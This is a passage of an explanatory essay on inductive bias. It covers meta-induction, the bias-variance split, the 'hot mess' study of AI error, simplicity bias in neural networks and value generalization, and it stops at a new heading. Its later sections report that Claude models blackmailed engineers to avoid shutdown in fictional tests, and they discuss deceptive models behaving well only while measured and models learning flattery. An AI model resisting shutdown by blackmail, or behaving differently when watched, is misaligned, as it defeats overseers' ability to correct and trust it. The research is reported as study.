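Their stronger result is about a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its training examples. Suppose there are n cases and the learner is given the labels of a small, randomly chosen fraction θ of them. Its error on the rest is at most about 2K/(nθ), where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program for the true rule. With K = 1,000, a million cases and 100,000 training examples, the bound is about 2%.

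The random choice of examples matters. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 and label each with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight numbers sees only the label 0. The simplest rule is then likely to be that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight. So a preference for simplicity can cause systematic error if the examples all come from one part of the range.

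Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that this simplest-rule learner is not computable either, but they suggest approximating it with ordinary compression programs. Sterkenburg replies to such proposals that every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. He adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture under some choice of programming language and time limit. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable method, and reasons for choosing one approximation over another look like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

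Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the mixture works. The bound of −log₂ w(i) holds for any positive weights, whether or not they favour short programs, so it requires only that every hypothesis has some weight. He would rather researchers asked which data a learner's bias suits, and he takes the same view of the simplicity bias that some researchers have found in neural networks.

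Lattimore and Hutter have a good answer to the claim that all learners are equivalent, since a learner that assumes structure gives up only problems that nobody could solve. But Sterkenburg seems right that their bias is no longer universal once it is built into a program that can run. Such a program also fails on some structured problems, as Putnam's sequences show.

### Success relative to rivals

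A computer can meet a weaker goal without assuming anything about the world: it can do nearly as well as the best predictor in a stated pool. Regret is how far a learner falls short of that predictor. The bound of −log₂ w(i) limits regret, and a computer can run the mixture if the pool is finite and its predictors are computable.

Schurz uses results like this in his theory of meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of prediction methods instead of to events. These methods can include any whose predictions are available, even that of someone who claims to be clairvoyant.

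A learner that copies whichever rival has done best so far can do worse than all of them. Suppose the pool contains only "always zero" and "always one", and we copy the leader, choosing "always one" in a tie. We then guess whichever digit has been more common so far, so if the sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, we are wrong every time, although each rival is right half the time.

Schurz's preferred method avoids this by averaging the rivals' predictions, with weights that depend on their past success. Suppose each prediction is a number between 0 and 1, and its error is its distance from the actual entry. Then on every possible sequence, the method's average error after n predictions with m rivals exceeds the best rival's by at most 1.77√(ln m / n). For ten rivals, that is less than 0.027 after 10,000 predictions and less than 0.003 after a million. Leshem's predictor applies the same idea to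 an infinite pool of rivals by adding them gradually.

Meta-induction's advantage is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. It has an advantage only on sequences where at least one rival beats a coin flip in the long run. If the rivals are programs and we weight all infinite sequences equally, those sequences have a total probability of zero, so the advantage doesn't affect the average.

However, the guarantee is only relative to the rivals in the pool, so if they are all bad, meta-induction may be bad too. Someone who can query meta-induction can also use Putnam's method to build a sequence on which its error is 1/2 or more at every entry. The guarantee then implies that every rival in the pool also averages an error of about 1/2 or more in the long run, even though some predictor outside the pool would have succeeded on that sequence.

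Schurz thinks meta-induction can also solve Hume's problem. The case for meta-induction is mathematical and doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. Meta-induction then favours ordinary induction about events because ordinary induction has the best track record so far. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019), Sterkenburg finds that this argument comes "remarkably close" to a justification of induction, though only a justification for sticking with it for now. A follow-up paper, subtitled *The Pool of Strategies* (2019), adds that the argument needs a kind of optimality that can handle a growing pool of strategies. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024), Schurz responds to the objection that his account covers only predictions about the near future.

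Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, accepts the mathematics but thinks it gives ordinary induction no justification, even for the next prediction. She argues that ordinary induction isn't justified by its current agreement with meta-induction, just as relying on a coin flip isn't justified when the coin happens to agree with careful scientific reasoning.

Her objection matters less to someone who only wants good predictions, because they can follow the weighted average itself. But they have to learn how each prediction turned out, because the weights depend on that track record.

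## Is some bias worth having, and does it shrink as learners improve?

An inductive bias can improve a learner's predictions by removing more of one kind of error than it adds of another. Statisticians show this by splitting a learner's expected error into three parts.

### Splitting the error

Suppose a learner estimates a quantity from a sample of data. Let f be the quantity's true average, and let the next value be f + e, where e is noise that averages zero and that no learner could predict. Let g be the learner's answer, which depends on the sample it received, and let m be the average of g over all the samples it might have received. The learner's mistake is then

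(f + e) − g = (f − m) + (m − g) + e.

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of the three terms, plus products of each pair. The products vanish when we average over samples and noise, because f − m is a constant, m − g and e both average zero, and the noise in the next value is independent of the sample. This leaves

expected squared error = (f − m)² + average of (m − g)² + average of e².

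Expected squared error is the sum of squared statistical bias, variance and noise. No learner can reduce the noise, but a learner can lower its expected error by accepting some bias if this reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

### Three tosses of a coin

Say we want to estimate a coin's chance of heads from three tosses. The obvious estimate is the raw frequency, heads/3. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives (heads + 1)/5, as if we had seen one extra head and one extra tail. After three heads, the raw frequency is 100% but Laplace's estimate is 80%, because his rule has an inductive bias towards 50%.

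If the true chance is p, the number of heads in three tosses averages 3p and has a variance of 3p(1 − p). The raw frequency therefore averages p, so it has no statistical bias, and its variance is p(1 − p)/3. Laplace's estimate has a bias of (3p + 1)/5 − p = (1 − 2p)/5 and a variance of 3p(1 − p)/25. The errors include no noise term because we are comparing the estimates with p, not with the next toss. The table also gives the errors for 300 tosses, where Laplace's rule becomes (heads + 1)/302.

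| Tosses | True chance | Raw frequency: error | Laplace: bias² | Laplace: variance | Laplace: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.0256 | 0.0108 | 0.036 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.00083 | 0 | 0.00082 | 0.00082 |
| 300 | 0.9 | 0.00030 | 0.000007 | 0.000296 | 0.00030 |

After three tosses of a fair coin, the error of Laplace's rule is about a third of the raw frequency's. If the true chance of heads is 90%, its error is about a fifth larger than the raw frequency's. Laplace's rule does better for any chance between about 12% and 88%, which surely covers most coins. For a machine part that fails 1% of the time, its error after three trials would be twelve times the raw frequency's.

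With 300 tosses, both methods have tiny errors, so the choice between them hardly matters. At a true chance of 0.9, the bias and variance of Laplace's method are both smaller than with fewer tosses. The trade-off between bias and variance therefore applies when choosing a method for a fixed amount of data. A learner with more data, or a better method, may be able to reduce both.

More data gradually outweigh a bias that is only a preference, like the one in Laplace's rule, but they can't overturn a bias that is a restriction, such as fitting only straight lines.

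### Rules of thumb

Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this split to defend human rules of thumb in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). One of their examples is "take-the-best", a rule for judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Starting with the most reliable, you check clues such as whether a city is the capital or has a team in the top football league. You base your answer on the first clue that distinguishes the two cities and ignore the rest.

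Take-the-best is biased, because several weaker clues can never outweigh a stronger one. But it learns only the order of the clues and which way each one points, so it varies little from sample to sample. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's tests on new pairs of cities, it beat more complex methods, including the decision-tree learner C4.5, at most sample sizes.

They also discuss investors who divide their money equally among all the available assets. The standard alternative is to calculate an optimal division, which requires estimating how each asset's returns vary with every other's. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a calculation that, with 50 assets, this method would need about 500 years of data to do better than equal shares. As with the coin, the simple rule does better because data are scarce.

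### Double descent

Machine-learning textbooks used to draw the trade-off as a U-shaped curve. As a model gets larger, its error on new cases first falls, because it can represent more patterns, and then rises, because it starts to fit the noise in its training data. Stuart Geman and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 1992. The curve implied that a network large enough to fit every training example perfectly, including the mislabelled ones, should predict badly.

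By the 2010s, researchers were training many networks of that size, and the networks often predicted well. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed a longer curve, which they named "double descent". In one experiment, they trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error on new images fell, rose to a peak where the model was just large enough to fit all the training images, and then fell again, below its earlier minimum.

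At the peak, only one setting of the model fits all the examples, noise included, so a small change in the data can change the model drastically. Larger models have many perfect fits, and the result depends on which one training selects and how well it matches the world. Zitong Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance separately in 2020. As their networks got wider, bias kept falling, while variance rose and then fell. Beyond a certain size, both can shrink even when the training data stay the same.

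### The Hot Mess of AI

In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues used the decomposition to ask how very capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, which would appear as bias. Or it might be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no consistent goal, which would appear as variance. The "hot mess" idea came from a 2023 blog post by the paper's senior author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He asked a few people to rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

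In the paper, variance is the scatter between repeated answers from one fixed model. The researchers collected 30 answers to each multiple-choice question, three for each of ten random sets of worked examples.

Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the total error that comes from variance. For coding tasks, they calculated it from unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Suppose a model's code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect score, which is 1 − p. It is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). If the model passes in 80% of runs, its error is 0.20, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 80%.

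The tasks included graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

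Their most robust finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held in every setting. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so they also compared answers to the same question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy.

This doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter, because some questions may allow long, plausible arguments for several answers. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

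The results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models had higher error-incoherence, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. Larger Gemma 3 models were also more incoherent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models were not. In the small networks trained to imitate an optimiser, bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

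In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

### A share of the error is not an amount

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more consistent. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and its variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04, its error-incoherence rises from 25% to 67%, although both kinds of error have fallen. The same happens with Laplace's rule. At a true chance of 0.9, variance makes up 30% of its error after three tosses and 98% after 300, while its total error becomes about 120 times smaller.

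Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a related problem in the paper's multiple-choice results on model size. In those runs, error-incoherence on a single question is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore scores 100%, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores only 12.5%. As a model learns to answer questions it used to get consistently wrong, error-incoherence tends to rise even if the model's answers vary less.

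Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families scored lower than the smallest on all four. They found the same on GPQA. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models are less coherent on hard questions, at least in the everyday sense of "coherent".

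The finding about length is harder to explain away. The ratio rose on the questions with longer reasoning, even though accuracy was lower on those questions, which would normally push the ratio down.

Other critics doubt that the ratio has much to do with danger. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its errors are almost entirely "incoherent", but they are so rare that it could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. RobertM also objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and that a deceptive system could behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it.

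Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post, and his team revised it. The new version describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But he defended the paper, saying he would rather have the model with low bias because any unintended goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same across copies and over time. He argued that AI companies work to reduce their models' total error, not to change its composition, so it is worth measuring what kind of error remains. He also classed deceptive systems as biased, since they consistently produce an outcome we don't want.

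That classification seems right, but it doesn't answer RobertM's worry, because a test can detect a bias only if the bias affects behaviour during the test. Most of the paper's tasks were science questions and software repairs, which give a model little chance to pursue a goal of its own. The results are therefore better evidence about how models make mistakes than about what they would do with a bad goal.

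### Evidence from other models

Studies with other measures have found plenty of systematic error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its single most likely response. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. As the models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while fully consistent errors stayed level or increased slightly. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that variance made up less of the error in larger models on easy questions.

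Coding agents, which write and run code over many steps, can fail consistently too. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 repeatedly produced much the same wrong fix on 19 of 50 tasks. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), every model tended to predict that scientific results would become public later than they did, with median errors from four months to more than two years.

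Other studies support the emphasis on variance. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) looked at repeated runs by agents from 11 model families and found that random choices could gradually carry an agent away from the sequence of steps that usually works, so that it failed at tasks it could do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' reliability, which includes consistency between runs, had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

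The most recent models differ widely in how much their scores vary between runs on the same task. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks in October 2026, with five runs per task and partial credit for incomplete solutions. The table shows three of the models. The last column is the standard deviation of a model's scores on the same task, averaged over tasks.

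| Model | Average score | Average if only the best of five runs counts | Spread between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 80.9% | 13.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 71.4% | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 66.7% | 16.9 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have similar averages, but Opus varied almost twice as much. For all three models, more than half of the gap to a perfect score remains when we count only the best run on each task. So a large part of their failure recurs from run to run, even though the tasks were long (Opus typically took 160 steps). But the benchmark's designers chose tasks that current models find hard, which probably increases the share of repeated failures.

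Models seem far more consistent when the questions are simple and the answers matter. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, 175 such questions 20 times each, such as whether it is safe to drive home after four beers. On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question, where 1 means no contradictions. The researchers avoided ambiguous questions and matters of taste, so their result doesn't rule out inconsistency on harder or vaguer questions.

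Reasoning may make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off while keeping everything else the same. For both models, on all five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

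This finding is compatible with the one about length, though the two seem opposed. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning and measured variance as a share of all error. Reasoning could make a model's mistakes rarer and more alike, even if its answers still vary more when it reasons for unusually long.

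### What averaging leaves behind

An overseer can reduce variance without understanding the model by running it several times and averaging the answers. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged, because the expected answer stays the same. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 answers to each question, each one a set of probabilities for the options, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents acting in the world, which usually can't undo an action and try again.

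Taking a majority vote can even reduce accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote among many of its answers will almost always choose the wrong one, so the chance of a right answer falls from 30% to nearly zero. When a model's most common answer is wrong, it is right only some of the time because its answers vary, and voting removes that variation.

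Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small, older models on 198 GPQA questions. Taking a vote among 64 answers instead of using a single answer made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to be right on 57% of the questions and Llama-3-8B less likely to be right on 66%. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

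Some bias also comes from the training objective, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from the intended one. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the right answers were clear. But they worry that it would dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly, because more capable models would push both their variance and their departure from the training objective towards zero. If a company wanted accurate answers but trained a model on ratings from people who like flattery, a better learner would flatter more reliably, and averaging its answers would not remove the flattery.

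## What biases do neural networks have, and do they fit the world?

Averaging a model's answers doesn't remove its systematic errors, so an overseer needs to know where the model's inductive bias fits the world and where it doesn't. A neural network's inductive bias depends on its architecture and on how training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers have to discover this bias by experiment because nobody specifies it when building the network.

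One way to find a network's biases is to give it random weights many times and count how often it computes each function before it has seen any data. Another is to train it on data that fit more than one rule and see which rule it learns.

### What untrained networks compute

A network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output has 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so it might compute any of 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. If random weights made all of these functions equally likely, a hundred million randomly drawn networks would almost certainly all compute different ones.

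Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran this experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) and found that some functions appeared again and again. All of these were simple, in the sense that their lists of 128 outputs were easy to compress. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a perceptron, a network with a single layer, favours functions that give nearly all inputs the same output when its weights are random. These functions are also simple.

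In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this simplicity bias makes networks predict well. They weakened the bias in some networks by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias made significantly fewer errors than networks with the weaker one. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked randomly among all the fitting functions did no better than chance, as Mitchell's argument implies.

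Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. This wasn't enough, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so about 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), as in Solomonoff's prior, the drop in probability cancels the growth in number, and the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. The strongly biased networks came close to this.

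If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the total probability of all functions of complexity K is proportional to 2^(K/2). Functions of complexity 100 are then together about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times more likely than those of complexity 20. Such a learner easily ends up with a complicated function even when a simple one fits the data.

Training changes a network's random starting weights, but these small networks still arrived at simple and complex functions in roughly the proportions that Mingard and colleagues had predicted from random sampling. They also found that weakening the bias raised the error on two standard collections of small images. They expect training to add further biases in large models such as GPT-4, so sampling random weights probably reveals only some of those models' biases.

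### Are real data simple?

A simplicity bias helps only if the functions people want to learn are simple. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the data. A million zeros have low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print them. No program that prints a typical record of a million coin flips is much shorter than the record itself, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2^(n−9) programs are at least ten bits shorter than an n-bit string, so they can print fewer than one in 512 of all n-bit strings.

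No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but any compression gives an upper limit on it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, a standard coding method can store that label in about −log₂ p bits, which is the network's log loss. With ten labels to choose from, a plain list takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per label, while coding with a network that gives the correct label a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits.

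To make the comparison fair, Goldblum and colleagues also counted the size of the compressed network and the code that runs it. The total was still well below the size of the plain list of labels for two image collections and for most of the tables they tried. Random labels would almost never compress like this, so the equal weighting in Wolpert's theorem describes these data sets very poorly.

Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, into images with one pixel for each column. They then used these images to train a type of network designed for photographs. Such a network looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Neighbours had no special relationship in these images, but the network still predicted new cases well.

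They found a similar bias in language models. Some number sequences can be generated by a formula. For example, (2 + i) × i, where i counts positions from zero, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave such a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the larger versions of GPT-3 favoured short formulas more. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text. But when the researchers gave the older model GPT-2 random weights and had it generate sequences of ten 0s and 1s, it also produced repetitive sequences, such as alternating 0s and 1s, far more often than patternless ones. That test counted only repetitive sequences as simple, which is a narrow definition.

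Their practical advice is to let a learner consider a very wide range of functions and give it a mild preference for simple ones. In one experiment they fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty that grew with the power of x. This learner did at least about as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and as a high-degree one when data were plentiful. The preference bias therefore gave the benefit of restricting the learner to simple functions without ruling out complex ones.

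### Small weights and short programs

Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This usually improves predictions, possibly because it favours short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a theorem about networks that can apply the same layers as many times as needed and store each weight to a fixed precision. Let K be a function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. As K grows, the smallest sum of squared weights with which such a network can compute the function approaches K/log₂ K, measured in units of the square of the smallest non-zero weight the network can store.

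Because the precision is fixed, this smallest sum is essentially the number of non-zero weights. In a network with N non-zero weights, each weight's value holds only a few bits, but specifying its position takes about log₂ N bits. The network can therefore store about N log₂ N bits, so a program of K bits needs about K/log₂ K weights, or roughly 50,000 for a program of a million bits.

The theorem is about the smallest network that computes a function, and training may never find that network. Musat connects weight decay with Solomonoff's prior only for the best possible solution to the training problem. Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that random weights drawn from the usual distributions don't reproduce that prior.

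### What do the theorems say about simplicity?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a simplicity bias doesn't yet explain why networks predict well. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect simplicity with good prediction, but they concern the simplicity of the whole set of functions a learner can choose from, not of the one function it ends up with. A set is simple in this sense if it can't fit arbitrary data.

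Suppose we know that some program of at most 20 bits computes the target function. There are about two million such programs. A program that is wrong on at least a quarter of all cases has at most a (3/4)⁶⁴ chance of fitting 64 random examples, or about one in a hundred million. So the chance that at least one program this bad fits the examples is at most about 2%. If we search these programs and find one that fits, we can be fairly confident that it is right more than three-quarters of the time.

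This argument doesn't depend on the programs being short. It works for any list of two million functions, however complicated, as long as we fix the list before seeing the data and it contains the target. Conversely, simple descriptions don't guarantee a simple set. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one adjustable number, α. By choosing α, we can match any labelling of as many suitably placed points as we like.

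Large networks don't have a simple set of functions to choose from. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, Zhang and others replaced the labels of training images with random ones. The same networks that predicted well with real labels fitted the random ones almost perfectly. The classical guarantees are therefore empty for these networks. Many researchers now say that training selects a simple function from all those that fit, and they call this Occam's razor, after the old advice to prefer the simpler explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that a simple individual function predicts better, and they point out that a function's simplicity depends on the encoding. In their view, calling this Occam's razor makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an established principle.

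Goldblum and colleagues calculate a limit on the error of individual trained networks, and on their tabular data sets it comes close to the actual error. But such limits are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in an encoding the researchers chose beforehand. This condition held for the data sets they compressed, but nothing guarantees that it will hold for others.

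One way to fill the gap is to claim that the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too strong, and the success of neural networks can't support the claim, because the claim is meant to explain that success. Another possibility is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A more modest answer is that a simplicity bias suits particular domains for particular reasons, such as the statistical regularities of photographs. This answer seems the most promising because researchers can test it one domain at a time, but it doesn't provide a general principle.

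### Where simplicity is the wrong bias

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They varied a network's activation function, which each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. It strongly affects how simple the network's functions tend to be. The standard choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For each task, they used a program to search for the activation function that gave the best predictions on held-back data.

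The search gained very little on image classification. Starting from ReLU, it found a function close to a smooth version of ReLU that engineers already use. But the learned activation functions did clearly better when the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing one of ten categories. In that task, the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions.

On 16 tables of real data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned activation functions closed the gap. In tables, a small change in an input can change the answer abruptly. For example, far fewer people commute on Saturday than on Friday, only one day earlier. The best level of complexity varied from table to table. These results are compatible with what Goldblum and colleagues found, because a network can predict a table well and still have a worse bias for it than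 a decision tree.

The two groups also measured simplicity differently. Teney and colleagues measured how much a network's output changes along a straight line between two examples. The rule that sorts whole numbers into odd and even has very low Kolmogorov complexity, but it is complex by their measure because the answer changes at every step. So a network could prefer functions that are simple by one measure but not by the other, which is the problem with encodings that Sterkenburg and colleagues raised.

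A simplicity bias can also make a network rely on the wrong clue. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The colour of the ground predicts the label perfectly and is easier to compute than the animal's shape. A network that relies on it will call a cow on a beach a camel every time, and test photographs from the same source won't reveal the problem. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Teney and colleagues steered networks towards different features of the same images by changing the activation function.

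### Orbits without Newton's law

A network's bias can also fit the data it predicts without fitting the law that produced them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems.

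The researchers then tested whether the network had acquired Newton's law, by which the force between a sun and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They trained it further to predict this force in our solar system, but gave it only 1% of the true values. A network whose bias matched Newton's law should have been able to fill in the rest, but this one predicted them poorly.

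The researchers also trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's answers. For five samples of simulated systems, the program found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law each time.

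Vafa and colleagues tried a similar test with the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label, trained networks on a few of these labels, and checked whether a network gave the same label to two sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. Yet the trained networks' preferred next moves were legal about 90% of the time. These networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, which is enough to predict legal moves.

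Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had no information at the start about which bins were next to each other. It could also draw on a long history of positions, which Newton's law doesn't need. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

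2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions are therefore enough.

Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use only two, they could read the force almost exactly from its internal activity with a simple linear formula. When it could use 100, they could read the force less precisely, but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly. Johannes Kepler had also described orbits as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them.

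The network with the longer history also predicted orbits better, so someone choosing by accuracy would pick the network whose internal activity matched Newton's law less well. That does no harm while every orbit is an ellipse, but a planet passing close to a second star doesn't follow an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that only fits curves would fail in unfamiliar cases like this.

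Their evidence is about what the network's activity contains, and Vafa and colleagues warn that a network may contain a quantity without using it in a new task. Both groups trained fairly small networks on a single subject, so their results are weak evidence about the physics that a large language model has learned. But they show that almost perfect predictions may not be enough to determine which rule a network follows.

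### Do values carry over to new situations?

Training a model to behave well involves a similar ambiguity. If a model refuses to blackmail anyone in a thousand training examples, it may have learned "don't harm people to get your way" or only "refuse in situations that look like these". A simplicity bias won't necessarily favor the rule the developers wanted, because the narrower one may be simpler for the network.

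*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, studied this in older Claude models. In earlier tests that used fictional dilemmas, some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

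The researchers had the most success with training examples in which users described their own ethical problems and the AI, facing no dilemma itself, gave careful advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests. The advice also reduced misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which direct training on dilemmas had not done. The quality of the answers mattered too. When the researchers omitted a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's written principles, the model still misbehaved in 19% of runs.

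Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in the training data. Most of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations, so it didn't specify how the model should behave when acting on its own with software tools. They suggest that in those situations the model fell back on patterns from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

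Training on cases that resemble a safety test can suppress misbehaviour on that test. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that the improvement "might not generalize well out-of-distribution", that is, to situations unlike the training examples.

A good score on a safety test is therefore weak evidence of safety if the developers trained the model on similar cases. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases similar to a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those cases.

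## What does a learner miss when its own choices decide what it sees?

Many learners' choices affect what they see next. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug no longer finds out how patients do on it, and a program that recommends films doesn't learn whether viewers would like the films it never shows. A mistaken belief can then last indefinitely, because acting on it keeps the learner from seeing the evidence that would correct it.

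### One unlucky try

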